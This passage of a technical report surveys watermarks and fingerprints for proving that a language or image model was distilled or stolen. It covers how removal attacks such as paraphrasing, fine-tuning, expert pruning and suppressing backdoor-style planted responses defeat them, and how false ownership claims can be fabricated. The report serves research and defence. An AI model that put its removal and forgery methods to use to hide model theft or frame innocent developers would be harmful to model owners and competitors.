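| GSM8K, school mathematics | 14% | 10% |
| Programming | 5% | 4% |
| General conversation | 1% | 1% |

For general conversation, the test did no better than chance. Even within mathematics, it missed most students when the questions were much easier than those the thief had used. A negative result is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if the owner guessed the domain. An owner with records of suspicious accounts can choose questions similar to the ones those accounts asked.

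All these students had learned from mathematics. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch a student that learned from the teacher's programming answers if the owner tested it on programming. Anthropic expects its own watermark to be sparser in code, so the mathematics results may overstate how well the test would work for programming.

### The thief's training recipe

Every training trace in the main experiment carried the mark. Another experiment mixed marked and unmarked traces from the same teacher, keeping the total at 1,900. With three-token windows and a 1% false-positive rate, the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked. It detected more than 90% of students once 75% of the traces were marked.

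However, 10% of 1,900 traces is only 190. In the 2024 experiments, the word-count test detected a student when 10% of its training data was marked, but that 10% was about 10,000 instruction-answer pairs. The number of marked answers may matter as much as their share, and the new experiments did not vary the two separately.

The students were trained with LoRA, a common method that trains only a set of added weights. The "rank" of these weights limits how complicated a change they can make to each layer. At rank 512, the default in the experiments, the test detected every student, but at rank 16 it detected only 16% of them. A thief who chose a low rank to save memory could therefore escape detection by accident. The number of passes through the data mattered less, and the test detected 78% of students after one pass.

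An owner can also make the mark easier for students to learn. Xu, Robey and colleagues start with a green list but favour mainly the green tokens that a small stand-in for the student already considers likely. Before choosing each token, they adjust its score in proportion to

q × (1 − L) if the token is green, or −q × L if it is not

where q is the stand-in's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. The idea is that a student will more readily learn to prefer a word it might have written anyway.

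Their p-value also relies on the random draw of the key, but it needs no decoys. If the student picks green tokens at an average rate g over n distinct windows, and a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

For example, if a student picks green tokens 52% of the time instead of 50% over 10,000 windows, the p-value is about 0.0003. In one comparison on GSM8K, the method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, and the teacher was no less accurate than with an ordinary green list. The method also left a stronger mark for the same answer quality in dialogue and programming. But it changes the teacher's probabilities, so the owner must give up some quality for a stronger mark.

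### Compression and further training

The term "watermark basin" comes from an experiment in which the Meta researchers had access to the weights. They trained one copy of a model on marked answers and another on unmarked ones. They then took the first copy's weight change, removed the part that pointed the same way as the second's, and used the remainder as the direction of the watermark. A small step along this direction erased the mark, but a much larger step in the direction of ordinary mathematics training did not. The researchers therefore expected the mark to survive most later changes to a student.

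The watermark survived mild compression. Storing each weight in 8 bits or setting the smallest 10% of weights to zero hardly affected the students' performance in mathematics and lowered detection by at most three percentage points. Harsher compression hid the watermark better but also damaged the students. Setting 30% of the weights to zero cut detection with three-token windows from 95% to 26% at a 1% false-positive rate, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 29%. Two ways of storing weights in 4 bits also lowered accuracy by about 15 points or more, so it's unclear whether a thief could hide the watermark with a gentler 4-bit method.

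Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate, did not hide the mark either. The researchers tried it on school mathematics, logic puzzles and instruction following, and the test still detected every student at the 5% level. However, each group had only 10 to 20 students, and the training moved their weights less than a tenth as far as further supervised training did. A developer's full-scale reinforcement learning could change a model much more.

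Supervised training on unmarked text hid the mark far more effectively. After two passes through 1,900 programming and science traces, the test detected only 1% or 2% of students at a 1% false-positive rate. After similar training on 1,206 mathematics traces in eight languages, it detected 16% with one-token windows and 4% with three-token windows. With one-token windows, the word-count test detected more students than this test did, 15% after the programming and science training and 34% after the mathematics training.

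This is a serious weakness, because the extra training raised the students' GSM8K scores by 1 to 7 points. A developer who trains on several datasets in turn might hide the mark without meaning to.

The researchers could still detect between 82% and 100% of these students at a 1% false-positive rate when they had access to the weights and the exact traces the thief had used. In the main text, they treat this as evidence that the mark remains in the weights, but in the appendix they more cautiously say it shows only that the students still retain those traces. On new questions, the same white-box test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

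Some other marks may last longer. *Radioactive Feedback* found that the preferences students had learned from a teacher's scores were still detectable after continued training.

### What the p-value covers

The p-value is valid only if the owner treats the real key exactly like the decoys. If the owner used old customer answers for the real key but generated new ones for the decoys with an updated model, the real key could stand out because the two model versions differ, even if the suspect is innocent. The owner should generate all 1,000 sets with the same model, settings and questions.

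A small p-value is evidence that the suspect's answers depend on the owner's key but, as with other text watermarks, doesn't show how the developer got the marked text. A service that forwards questions to the owner's model would also produce a small p-value, without having trained anything. In that case, ordinary watermark detection should find the full mark in a few long answers.

The false-positive rate also averages over all the keys the owner might have drawn, but a real owner may use one key for a long time. The researchers checked all 1,000 keys on 129 sets of answers from 43 clean models, each run at three temperatures. At the 5% level, the median key flagged 4.3% of the sets, but one key in ten flagged about 10% or more. The worst key flagged 23% to 26%, depending on the window length.

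Some keys will do badly by chance. The researchers calculated that the worst of 1,000 fair keys would usually flag no more than 13.5% of the sets. That calculation assumes that one model's answers at three temperatures are independent. If the three always gave the same result, the limit would be about 21%, so part of the excess may come from having only 43 models. An owner can likewise test a key on clean models before using it, and replace it if it flags too many. Otherwise, an unlucky key could lead to false accusations against several competitors.

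The p-value also applies to only one test of one suspect in one domain. An owner who tests four suspects in five domains each runs 20 tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation at or below 1%, the Holm–Bonferroni correction requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.01/20, or 0.0005. With 999 decoys, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, even if the real key ranks first. Reaching 0.0005 would take 1,999 decoys and about 900 hours of preparation for each domain.

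Choosing one domain for each suspect in advance would reduce the 20 tests to four. The smallest p-value would then have to be at most 0.0025. With 999 decoys, the real key would meet that threshold if it ranked first or second.

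## Attempts to remove a watermark

A thief who expects to be tested may try to remove the evidence. Adversarial training can keep dataset inference from detecting stolen data, and further training on unmarked text can keep the test in *Watermark Basins* from detecting an inherited watermark. Researchers have tried to remove most other kinds of watermark, including bit strings in the weights and secret prompts.

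### What counts as removal

Successful removal has to meet three conditions. The watermark's detection score must fall below the decision threshold, at which the owner would claim the model. The model must remain useful, since otherwise deleting it would count as removal. Removal must also cost less than training a comparable model legitimately, or the thief gains nothing by stealing.

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, quantified the first two conditions. They set each threshold by testing 100 random keys on 20 or 30 unmarked models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%, and they let the thief lose at most five percentage points of accuracy. A court would probably want a much lower false-positive rate, which would require a higher threshold. That would make removal easier, so a mark that fails this test would do no better in court.

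Whether a watermark falls below the detection threshold also depends on how much text the owner collects. Some removals that seem complete look less complete when the owner tests more text.

Inventors of watermarks often test them only against changes that an honest user might make, such as ordinary fine-tuning or compression. But a thief can read the paper that describes the watermark. Tests should therefore assume that the thief knows how the scheme works and lacks only the secret key, as cryptographers do when they judge a cipher. For example, the bit string of Uchida and colleagues survived every standard change to the weights that Lukas and colleagues tried, but it did not survive a change they designed specifically against it.

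Knowing how a scheme works helps a thief much less than knowing its secrets. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested this on a fingerprint that uses secret prompts to reveal which of two words a model prefers. A thief who had the prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely. One who knew the method and its settings but not the word pairs escaped much less often, and one who knew only the general method almost never escaped.

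### Changes to stolen weights

Lukas and colleagues were the first to systematically compare watermarking schemes and removal methods on image classifiers. Using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, they tested eleven schemes, including the bit string, the abstract trigger images of Adi and colleagues, entangled watermarks and *DAWN*, against 29 removal methods. These methods altered the images before classification, altered the model's weights, or extracted a new model. For each pairing of scheme and removal method, both the owner and the thief could choose their best settings.

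None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, removing any of the marks lowered the stolen model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points, except for the entangled watermark, where it was three. Altering the images often failed, while extraction was the most effective approach. No single method removed every mark on ImageNet, but a combination of two removed all eleven on both datasets, so a thief could succeed without knowing which scheme the owner had used.

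Removing a watermark was also cheap. Training the ImageNet model from scratch took 100 hours on a rented processor and cost $43, while one effective form of extraction took 23 hours and cost about $10. These prices exclude the cost of obtaining data, which was the more serious obstacle. The thief needed at least 5,000 suitable unlabelled pictures for CIFAR-10 and 500,000 for ImageNet. When the thief used pictures from an unrelated collection, nearly all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and the thief could not make an accurate copy of the ImageNet model.

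The study is five years old and covers only classifiers. Two watermarks introduced in 2026 for language models did better, but so far only in tests by their inventors.

*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for specialised models in medicine, finance and law. The owner makes the model treat a rare word as a secret synonym for a common technical term. To test a suspect model that writes text, the owner swaps the two words in a question and checks whether the answer keeps its meaning. On a legal question-answering model, 92% of swaps passed this check, compared with 3% on the same model without the watermark.

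Pruning 40% of the legal model's weights lowered the pass rate to 80% and reduced accuracy by about three points. Merging the model with another instead lowered the pass rate to 55%, with almost no downside for the thief. Even 55% is far above the 3% false-positive rate, so the owner would still have evidence. But Cheng and colleagues measured that rate on only one unmarked model per task, and on one medical task 22% of swaps passed on the unmarked model. The swaps also reuse eight word pairs by default, so 100 swaps provide less evidence than 100 independent trials.

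Cheng and colleagues also tried two removal methods designed to defeat their own scheme. One erased the watermark completely but cut a medical model's score on its task from 86 to 66. The other did less harm but left watermark scores between 55 and 92 out of 100 on the medical and financial models.

The second scheme is for mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of their work among many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) trains three secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find where those experts would have acted, then counts the green words that follow. Across eight models, the test recognised 92.5% of 300-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. The mark lowered average benchmark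 accuracy by 0.4 points.

The researchers attacked two of these models in detail, OLMoE and a DeepSeek model. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text, the test still detected 60% of OLMoE's texts and 66% of DeepSeek's. Most of the decline occurred in the first 500 steps. Detection of two competing watermarks, also stored in the weights, fell to between 17% and 39%.

A thief who knows the scheme can narrow the search to 104 candidate experts in OLMoE or 169 in the DeepSeek model, but can't tell which three carry the watermark. Disabling all the candidates erased the watermark, but also lowered accuracy by 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively and made the models' text much less natural by a standard measure. Disabling three quarters of them lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 3.8 points and reduced detection to 43% and 35% of texts.

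te Lintelo and colleagues had decided beforehand that removal meant detecting fewer than half of the texts, at no greater loss of accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning causes. By that standard, disabling three quarters of the candidates fails because it costs too much. Under the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues, the model would still count as useful. But the mark would not be gone, because these detection rates are for single texts. An owner who collected 20 texts from the damaged OLMoE model would expect to flag about nine. With a 1% false-positive rate, an innocent model would have three or more flagged only about once in 1,000 tests, if the errors on different texts are independent.

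The scheme depends on the original, unmarked weights staying private, because a thief who had both versions could compare them. Te Lintelo and colleagues did not test whether a thief could work out the green list from the model's text, as other researchers have done with similar watermarks.

### A second extraction from the stolen copy

A thief who has the weights can also query the stolen model privately, without fees or logs, and train a new model on its answers. Like any extraction, this removes bit strings and usually removes planted responses. A mark can survive only if it affects the answers to ordinary queries.

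The green-list watermark of te Lintelo and colleagues can carry over to a student model trained on a marked model's output. They had each marked model continue 40,000 short web passages and trained a conventional Llama model on the results. Their test flagged 79% of the texts from the OLMoE student and 81% of those from the DeepSeek student, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked models. The students were 2.4 and 3.1 points less accurate than their teachers, so this training reduced accuracy more than compression did and removed little of the mark. The same words are green throughout the text, which probably helps the student learn to prefer them.

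The secret synonyms also survived distillation in the one case that Cheng and colleagues report. They distilled a medical model using two gigabytes of general text, and after five passes the student model had a watermark score above 70. Marks planted by the rival methods did not transfer, probably because the synonyms are real words that occasionally appear in ordinary text, whereas a student may never see an artificial trigger.

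### Rewording the harvested text

A thief who has only the teacher's answers can reword them before training a student. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, measured how well this works and its drawbacks. They collected 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model, and trained small Llama models on them. For a green-list watermark with a one-token window, 30,000 tokens of the larger student's output gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸.

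The researchers first ran the answers through a paraphrasing program, which raised the p-value to 10⁻⁷, still strong evidence of the watermark. They then made the program avoid words that the watermark seemed to favour, and the watermark was no longer detectable (p = 0.74).

Removing the watermark also removed most of what the student gained from training. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of 10, the student scored 2.64 before training and 3.99 after training on the marked answers. Training on ordinary paraphrases raised its score to 3.40. Training on the targeted paraphrases, which erased the mark, raised it only to 2.94, less than a quarter of the original improvement. Paraphrasing also took more than 30 hours on eight high-end processors, while training the student took about one. However, the paraphrasing program dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do less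 damage.

A third method left the training text alone and adjusted the trained student's word choices as it wrote. It took under four hours to prepare and did not lower the MT-Bench score, though it slowed the student's writing slightly. Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the watermark thoroughly, but in their tests the p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.03 with 20,000 and 0.01 with 30,000, which suggests that a small bias remained. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a p-value of around 10⁻¹².

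Longer windows made the watermark easier for the thief to hide. With a two-token window, ordinary paraphrasing was enough to prevent the word-count test from detecting the green list, even with a million tokens. For SynthID-Text with the same window, the test didn't detect the watermark in the student even when the thief made no attempt to remove it. Basin alignment has since detected students that word counts usually missed, so some of these watermarks may still be detectable with a stronger test.

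A developer can also weaken a watermark unintentionally by training on answers from several suppliers. When half of the training data came from a teacher with a green list and half from one with SynthID-Text, the p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green list and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text.

Marks in meaning or behaviour should survive rewording better than marks in exact words, and VertMark provides some evidence for this. When another language model rewrote the marked models' answers, the pass rate fell only from 85% to 83% in medicine and from 92% to 85% in law, but it fell from 91% to 63% in finance. Rewriting cut detection of the mixture-of-experts watermark, which depends on exact words, to 35% of texts for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek.

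Those experiments tested rewording a stolen model's finished answers, not a student's training data. They therefore don't show whether a student trained on reworded data would still learn the statements Ma and colleagues planted, or the habit of asking follow-up questions. A thief could also delete an odd statement or a closing question, which would be easier than disguising thousands of word choices.

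The student's later training also matters. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that a defence meant to make a teacher's answers less useful to students can look effective immediately after distillation and then fail after reinforcement learning. Traits that nobody planted deliberately can survive further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared answers from 12 public models that other developers had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, and traced all 12 to that teacher. However, none of these developers is known to have been hiding their model's origin, and the experiment included only two models that had not learned from DeepSeek-R1, the original base models.

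### Secret prompts against a determined thief

Watermarks that pair secret prompts with planted responses do well in ordinary robustness tests. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on a public instruction collection removed none of the three marks tested. But when the thief combined the stolen model with two others and served their joint answers, one way of combining them suppressed all the planted responses, and another suppressed between 78% and 100% on average, depending on the mark. Accuracy on six benchmarks stayed about the same or improved.

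The thief did not need to know the secret prompts but had to run three models instead of one, and the two helper models were about as large as the stolen one. Someone who already has two comparable models has less reason to steal a third, so this threat is more realistic for a specialised model than for a general one.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes, most based on planted responses and a few on unplanted ones. They assumed that the thief had the model's weights and knew how the scheme worked, but did not know the secret prompts and had no other model of the same quality. The stolen model gave none of the expected responses for eight schemes, and 94% and 65% of the owner's queries failed for the other two. The model usually lost little quality, and hiding one well-known mark lowered its average benchmark score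 by less than 5%.

The paper's abstract calls this a complete bypass of all ten schemes, which overstates the last two results. If an owner planted 128 pairs, with each response drawn at random from 1,000 words, and 94% of the pairs failed, about eight would still work. An independent model would have only about a 10⁻¹² chance of matching that many. With 16 pairs, about one would still work, which is weak evidence. Planting more pairs and choosing responses at random can therefore matter more than the percentage a thief suppresses.

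Owners can't easily fix this problem by making the model memorise the pairs less strongly. The responses would stand out less from ordinary ones, making them harder for the thief to hide, but they might not survive fine-tuning. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) proposes a new kind of secret prompt, but it assumes a thief who doesn't know what form the mark takes. This is a weaker attacker than the one Nasery and colleagues used.

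Another approach is to put a statistical watermark in all the model's answers on a chosen topic. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that such a watermark was still detectable every time after one model translated the answers into Chinese and a different one translated them back. More queries made it easier to detect, even after deliberate paraphrasing. The scheme for which 65% of queries failed in the tests by Nasery and colleagues was of this general type, so a thief who studies the watermark may do better than one who only rewords the answers.

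In the experiments by Fu and Nasery and their colleagues, the thief hid the planted responses while the model was answering but left them in the weights. If a court ordered access to the weights, the owner could run the model without the thief's filter, and many of the pairs should work again.

The table compares how much of each watermark remained with what the thief lost in trying to remove it. The detection figures measure different things in different schemes, so they can only be compared within a scheme.

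| Mark | Change | Detection left | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven classifier marks (Lukas and colleagues) | Best removal for each, CIFAR-10 | All below the threshold | Under 1 point |
| Same marks | Best removal for each, ImageNet | All below the threshold | Up to 3 points |
| Secret synonyms, legal model (Cheng and colleagues) | 8-bit storage | 80% of swaps, from 92% | 0.8 points |
| Same mark | Merging | 55% of swaps | 0.4 points |
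| Marked experts, OLMoE (te Lintelo and colleagues) | 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | 60% of texts, from 95% | Not reported |
| Same mark | 4-bit storage | 90% of texts | 1.1 points |
| Same mark | Disabling all candidate experts | 1% of texts | 5.3 points |
| Same mark | Distillation into a new model | 79% of texts | 2.4 points |
| Green list, one-token window (Pan and colleagues) | Ordinary paraphrasing | p-value 10⁻⁷, from 10⁻⁷⁸ | 15% of MT-Bench score |
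| Same mark | Targeted paraphrasing | p-value 0.74 | 26% of MT-Bench score |
| Same mark | Adjusting the finished student | p-value 0.01 | None |
| Three secret-prompt marks (Fu and colleagues) | Combining with two other models | 0% to 22% of responses | Almost none |
| Ten mostly secret-prompt schemes (Nasery and colleagues) | Hiding the expected responses | None for eight, 6% and 35% for two | Usually little |

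### Raising the thief's cost

Defenders of imperfect marks reply that removing them still burdens a thief. Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that, under their scheme, a thief must either train the model further or accept a worse one. Their figures support this, as does the damage that targeted paraphrasing did to Pan and colleagues' student model. The argument is much weaker for secret prompts, which a thief can often suppress with little loss of quality.

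Lukas and colleagues reject this argument in the case of image classifiers, since $10 of computing will not deter anyone. They are right about the computing, but their results also show that removing a watermark is much harder for a thief without suitable pictures. The same watermark therefore protects an owner better when the training data are rare, such as scans of an uncommon disease, than when anyone can download them. Removal also gets easier over time, because the first person to work out a method can publish it. Lukas and colleagues released their code so that inventors could test new watermarking schemes against it.

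An imperfect watermark may still be useful because the thief can't check whether it is gone. Without the secret key, a thief who disables half of the experts that might carry the mark in a mixture-of-experts model can't tell whether the marked ones were among them. The owner may still detect the mark if the thief stops too early, but disabling more experts makes the model worse. An owner can add to this uncertainty by using several kinds of mark, such as a bit string, secret prompts and a text watermark. Lukas and colleagues removed eleven different marks, but each from a separate model, so their study doesn't show how hard it would be to remove several from one model.

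This deterrent works only if the thief expects a test, because the mark itself does not make stolen answers less useful. In *Watermark Basins*, student models trained on marked mathematics solutions did as well as one trained on unmarked solutions. A thief who thinks nobody will check has no reason to remove the mark, so even a fragile mark can reveal the theft.

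## Mistaken and dishonest ownership claims

Researchers designed most ownership tests to catch a thief who hides the evidence, and assumed the accuser was honest. But a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that matches models nobody stole, and an honest one can wrongly conclude from a real match that a model was stolen.

### Registering and judging a claim

In their work on false claims, Liu and colleagues describe a general procedure that fits most trigger-based tests. Before releasing a model, the owner puts together a file with their name, the model, the triggers and the expected answers. The owner then computes a cryptographic commitment to this file, which is a short string that reveals nothing about the file's contents. The owner can't later swap in a different file that fits the same string. The owner posts the string somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a public bulletin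 board.

If a dispute arises, the owner opens the file for a judge, who checks four things:

1. The file matches the commitment.
2. The commitment is older than any commitment by the suspect model's maker.
3. The owner's model gives the expected answers to enough of the triggers.
4. The suspect model does too.

The judge accepts the claim only if all four checks pass. The last check needs only black-box access, and the suspect model's maker doesn't have to know about it. For dataset inference, the private and public images replace the triggers, and the judge compares the two groups instead of counting answers.

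The judge has to set a threshold before any claim arrives and apply it to everyone. Setting it requires training some watermarked, independent and stolen models in advance. For the abstract trigger images of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 10% if it is based on the highest score among independent models and 48% if it is based on the lowest score among stolen copies. The mixed threshold is the midpoint, 29%.

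The stolen copies behind these figures kept an unusually large part of the watermark. Liu and colleagues made them by fine-tuning the owner's model on its own answers, because they wanted the strictest threshold to be as hard as possible for a dishonest accuser to meet. A thief who trains new weights keeps much less of the watermark. For entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10, the mixed threshold is 33% and the strictest is 64%. Jia and colleagues found that their triggers worked on extracted copies only 19 percentage points more often than on unmarked models, so an honest owner would probably lose at either threshold.

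With dataset inference, an independent CIFAR-10 model scored as high as 90% on a normalised scale, while a stolen copy scored as low as 73%, so no threshold can separate independent models from stolen ones. This is consistent with the false positives that Szyller and colleagues had already found.

### Claims prepared in advance

The date on the commitment protects against ownership claims forged after the model is finished. Someone who obtains the model can add a second mark, recover the owner's mark, or search for inputs that happen to work as a mark. All three methods require the model to exist already, so the forger's commitment will be later than the owner's. However, this protects only owners who made a commitment, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model whose owner had.

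A dated commitment does not prevent a false claim prepared before the accused model exists. Adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. An accuser can register such images as watermark triggers and list the wrong answers they tend to produce as the expected outputs. When an honest competitor later releases a model that makes the same mistakes, the model appears to carry the accuser's watermark. The accuser needs training data similar to the competitor's, but no access to the competitor's model.

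Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes, 11 based on watermarks and five on fingerprints, and attacked six of them. Four of those six appear earlier in this report. The other two are the blind watermark of Zheng Li and colleagues, which uses triggers that look like ordinary training pictures, and the adversarial fingerprint of Nils Lukas and colleagues, which uses altered images that should fool the owner's model and its copies but no other models.

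Each false claim used 100 triggers. The table shows the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, in which the innocent model's design and training images differed from the accuser's. It also shows results for Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises facial features. Scores are percentages of triggers matched, except for dataset inference, where they are normalised effect sizes.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10: independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim's score | Rekognition: highest of the three thresholds | False claim's score |
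|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract triggers | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Entangled watermark | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 3.7 | 68.0 |
| Blind watermark | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100 | 94.3 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| *DAWN* | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Adversarial fingerprint | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100 | 20.0 | 99.9 |

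At the mixed threshold, every false claim succeeded. The paper's text says that only the blind watermark resisted false claims at the extracted threshold, but the figures show that *DAWN* also resisted them in this setting. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, only the blind watermark did.

The Rekognition result is the most worrying because Liu and colleagues knew nothing about Amazon's model or its training data. They trained their own model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Dataset inference on Rekognition gave an effect size of zero when run honestly, so Amazon had probably not used those photographs, but it gave 99.9% when run dishonestly.

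A false accuser doesn't need a very good model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim a competitor's model with 86% accuracy at the mixed threshold of all six schemes. The main limit on false claims is the data. Liu and colleagues suggest that such claims may be impossible against models trained on rare or private collections, but they did not test this.

These results also show how misleading the usual p-value for triggers can be. If an innocent ten-class model matches 69 of 100 triggers, the binomial formula gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The formula assumes random labels, but here the accuser chose them.

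### What a judge can do

The most direct remedy is for a trusted party, instead of the accuser, to choose the triggers and their labels and give them to the owner before training. The drawback is that every owner has to get triggers this way for every model, although few will ever go to court. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the model, so the trusted party can wait until there is a dispute. Liu and colleagues point out that this remedy doesn't work for *DAWN*, whose triggers come from customers, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training set beforehand.

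A public random draw could do the same job without a trusted party. The owner would commit to 100 images, wait for an unpredictable number, such as a national lottery result, and use it to assign the labels. An independent model would then match each trigger only by chance, however the owner had chosen the images, so the binomial formula would be valid again. The judge would have to count how many sets the owner had registered, since someone who registers thousands can present the one that matches best by chance.

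The choice of inputs also matters when comparing weights. HuRef is a fingerprint that combines a language model's weights with chosen input tokens. *SELF* (2025) reports that an accuser who picks those tokens can make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Llama 2 7B without changing either model. A judge should therefore choose the inputs here too.

The judge can run triggers that already exist on several independent models and reject the claim if those models appear stolen too. The dishonest triggers in the experiments made independent models appear stolen most of the time, so testing a few should usually be enough. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuser could learn about the judge's models by bringing many claims, and suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for each one. The check also fails if the suspect model's maker has no dated commitment, because the accuser can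 then tailor the triggers to that one model.

Developers can try to protect themselves with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of matching triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the mixed threshold for abstract triggers. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and can make training 3 to 30 times longer. A thief can use the same kind of training to hide stolen data from dataset inference, so a judge can't treat it as a sign of innocence.

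*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* argues that false claims would fail in practice because a court would also expect records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills. Requiring such records would help against someone who marks a downloaded model and claims to have built it. It helps less here, because the accuser did train a model and has the records to prove it, but those records don't show where the suspect model came from.

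### Targeted fingerprints

Many fingerprints compare how two models respond to inputs that the owner selects. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that a dishonest owner can pick inputs to which all competent models respond alike. With one existing method, ModelDiff, such inputs reduced the average distance between unrelated dog-breed classifiers from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The evidence against another method, Zest, is weaker, because even with such inputs, unrelated models remained farther apart than the average copy was from its original.

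Their remedy is to make the owner register a target in advance, such as a tiny black-and-white logo of 256 squares. The owner then slightly alters a set of test images until the model's responses spell out the logo, one bit per square. To test a suspect model, the judge reads the 256 bits from its responses and counts the errors. If an unrelated model gets each bit right with probability 1/2, the judge can choose the permitted error rate τ so that

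Σ C(k, d) × (1/2)ᵏ ≤ κ, summed over d = 0 to τk

Here k is the number of bits, d is the number of errors, and κ is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With k = 256 and κ = 10⁻⁹, the judge can allow up to 80 errors.

Shao and colleagues' method recognised all 48 copies of four image classifiers, including fine-tuned, pruned and extracted ones. It flagged none of the 144 pairings of a classifier with a copy of a different one, while five earlier black-box methods flagged between 4% and 40% of them. All 144 pairings come from the same four original models, so they are much weaker evidence than 144 separately trained models would be. Shao and colleagues then tried to get their method to support a false claim by preparing test images that targeted unrelated models. Those models' error rates hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

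The limit of 10⁻⁹ doesn't cover a dishonest owner, because it assumes that every bit is a fair coin toss. This assumption can fail even when the owner is honest. In one version of the method, when the judge could see only the top label, unrelated models got 37% of the bits wrong on average, or about 94 errors. Coin tosses would average 128 errors, with a standard deviation of 8. The real false-positive rate could therefore be much higher than the formula gives. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of resistance to false claims. Their method also depends on a trusted registry that doesn't exist yet, which they suggest a patent office or an AI regulator could run.

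Results for language models are less clear-cut. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reports a score of 0.30 for an Italian version of Llama 3 and 0.35 for four models that are not derived from Llama 3, so no threshold would flag the Italian model without also flagging the other four.

### Innocent models that carry a real mark

An independently trained model can also learn a mark from its training data. *RAFP* (2025) considers an accuser who registers a secret prompt and response and also posts them on a public web page. A developer who collects that page trains on the pair, and the accuser then uses the valid, earlier commitment to claim the finished model. A random draw gives no protection, because the model did learn the response. In a simulation, longer responses took more training examples to plant, but even 54-token responses took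 fairly few. The paper recommends using longer responses and removing duplicates from training data, which limits how often any planted pair appears in training.

With text watermarks, this can happen unintentionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which require providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine, have applied since 2 August 2026. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models that now watermark their text, and notes that the mark remains when someone copies the text. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. About 190 organisations have signed the EU code of practice, and other large developers are adding their own marks.

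A developer could therefore train on watermarked text without querying the owner's model. The text could come from public websites, from an archive licensed from a publisher that uses Claude for translation, or, if the watermark survives a second round of training, from another company's model that was trained on Claude's outputs.

Showing that a suspect model carries an owner's watermark key does not prove that it was distilled from the owner's model. *Watermark Basins* states that a suspect's answers can come to depend on the key only through distillation. That is true in the paper's experiments, where the researchers controlled all the student models' fine-tuning data. Outside the laboratory, a positive result shows at most that watermarked text reached the model somehow.

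How often this misleads an owner depends on how many innocent models train on enough marked text to test positive. Suppose 10 of 100 competing models were distilled from the owner's, and the test detects 8 of them. If it also flags 18 of the other 90 because they trained on marked web text, fewer than a third of the flagged models were distilled from the owner's. This could happen even if every positive result had a p-value of 0.001, because all the flagged models would have trained on marked text.

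The figure of 18 is invented, and the published experiments don't provide a measured one because their student models trained directly on the teacher's answers. The closest evidence is that basin alignment did no better than chance when at most 10% of a student's fine-tuning data was marked. This suggests that a small proportion of marked web text in the training data would usually go undetected.

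But those students trained on only 1,900 answers. If 0.1% of a large model's 10 trillion training tokens are marked, the model trains on 10 billion marked tokens, about 700 times as many tokens as in the whole training set of the 2024 study of green lists. The same windows would recur far more often, which helps a model learn the mark, but unmarked text containing those windows would also recur and dilute the mark. Only an experiment at that scale could show which effect is stronger.

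An owner can still look for evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. In *Watermark Basins*, the test detected the mark mainly on questions similar to the student's training questions. Marked web text should therefore leave a trace mostly in the kinds of writing that people publish, such as press releases and translations. A strong trace in long mathematical reasoning is harder to explain by marked web text, unless someone has published a collection of the teacher's solutions.

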